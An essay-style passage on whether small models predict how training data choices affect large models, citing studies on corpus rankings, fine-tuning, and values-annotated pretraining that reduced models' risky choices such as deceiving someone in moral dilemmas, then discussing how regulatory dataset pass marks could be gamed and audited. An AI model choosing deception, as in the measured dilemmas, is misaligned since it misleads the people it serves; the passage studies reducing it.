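One study tested whether small models can show which corpus will produce the best large one. For each pair of corpora, the researchers checked whether the corpus that gave the better small model also gave the better large one. Models with 150 million parameters predicted the winner at a billion parameters about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, later exceeded 85% with models that took about a hundred-thousandth of the computing power to train. They measured how often the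 next word of a worked solution was among a small model's five most likely guesses, rather than asking the model to solve problems.

These results concern how well models answer questions about subjects such as science and common sense, not whether they cause harm. They may also depend on the training settings. Wang and colleagues criticise *DataDecide* for using fixed settings across corpora. In their tests on 23 datasets, the rank correlation between small models and carefully tuned larger ones was below 0.75 when they trained the small models at the usual learning rates, but above 0.92 at much lower rates.

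Some rankings of training data change with a small difference in model size. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) found that repeating a dataset 36 times was better than 24 times for a model with 35 million parameters, but worse for one with 80 million. Rankings can also change in fine-tuning. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared pairs of datasets and found that the same one was better for models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters in 17 of 21 pairs, or 81%.

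The most relevant evidence on safety comes from *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* by Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026). They added short comments to about 10% of the pretraining documents, each judging its document by a written set of values. They then gave the models moral dilemmas in which one option was risky, such as deceiving someone. Adding the comments throughout pretraining, rather than only at the end, reduced risky choices by about 4 percentage points in a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 19 points in one with 3 billion. The larger model also trained on five times as much text, so its size may not be the only reason for the larger reduction. The two methods differed by about the same amount at both scales in how well the models resisted attacks meant to make them break their rules.

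A developer who had tested only the smaller model would have got the direction of the effect right but greatly underestimated the benefit. Small models can help researchers choose which dataset changes to study, but researchers have to measure the smallest cut that predicts less harm on models close to the size of the real product.

Researchers could start with the *DataDecide* models, which are public along with their training data. They could compute a metric for each of the 25 corpora and test the existing models for harmful output, without any new pretraining. Even with no noise, 25 datasets would leave a true R² of 0.6 uncertain between about 0.3 and 0.8. The corpora also differ in many ways at once, so a strong result would still need to be followed up with a controlled study.

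A full study is most practical with fine-tuning. Chen, Lee and colleagues' datasets have only about 1,000 examples each, so a company could afford hundreds of pairs and test some of them with real customers.

### When the metric becomes a pass mark

Regulators may want to turn a dataset metric into a legal limit. A draft Chinese national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, bars providers from collecting data from any source in which more than 5% of the information is "illegal and unhealthy". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says it is unclear how far Chinese companies will follow the country's generative AI standards. It also links the standards to the leadership's concern about output that the Communist Party finds objectionable, which is not the same as harm to users. Validating the 5% limit would require showing that enforcing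 it leads to models that cause less of a specified harm.

A pass mark changes how developers behave, which can invalidate the study that supports it. Suppose the study examined filters that companies had chosen for ordinary reasons, such as improving the quality of the text. A company that has to pass will look for the easiest way to lower the metric. It might delete only the pages that the regulator's classifier recognises, or split long toxic pages from clean ones until the toxic share falls. The study didn't cover these changes, so its results wouldn't apply to them.

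Companies may also stop adjusting a product as soon as it passes. In Schultzberg's chatbot example with a true R² of 0.6, the rule allows a 10% risk of no benefit at the threshold, but only about 5% of the launched changes bring no benefit, because many clear the threshold easily. If every company adjusted its product until it only just passed, the failure rate would approach 10%.

The most serious problem with a pass mark is that if companies measure harm only for datasets that fall short of it, nobody will notice when passing datasets start to produce harmful models. Schultzberg simulated a similar problem at a company with a chatbot, where large score gains stopped helping users partway through. In each period after that, the company launched about 19 of 150 proposed changes, and about six of the 19 (31%) failed to help, although the launch rule was supposed to keep the failure rate to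 at most 10%. Monitoring the remaining live experiments detected the problem in only 1.7% of simulations, because those experiments rarely included the failing changes. When the company also ran live experiments on a random 40% of the changes it launched, it detected the problem in 96% of simulations, typically after three or four periods.

A regulator could choose some passing datasets at random and require a full study of the resulting models, including their effects on users. It should choose them only after developers have finalized their data, so that no one can prepare data more carefully for the studies. Researchers should also train models on a few failing datasets under controlled conditions, because otherwise no one can discover whether the limit is rejecting data that would produce safer models. Li and colleagues' corpus with 10% of its text from 4chan would probably fail any limit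 on toxicity, yet after post-training it produced a much less toxic model than the clean corpus did.
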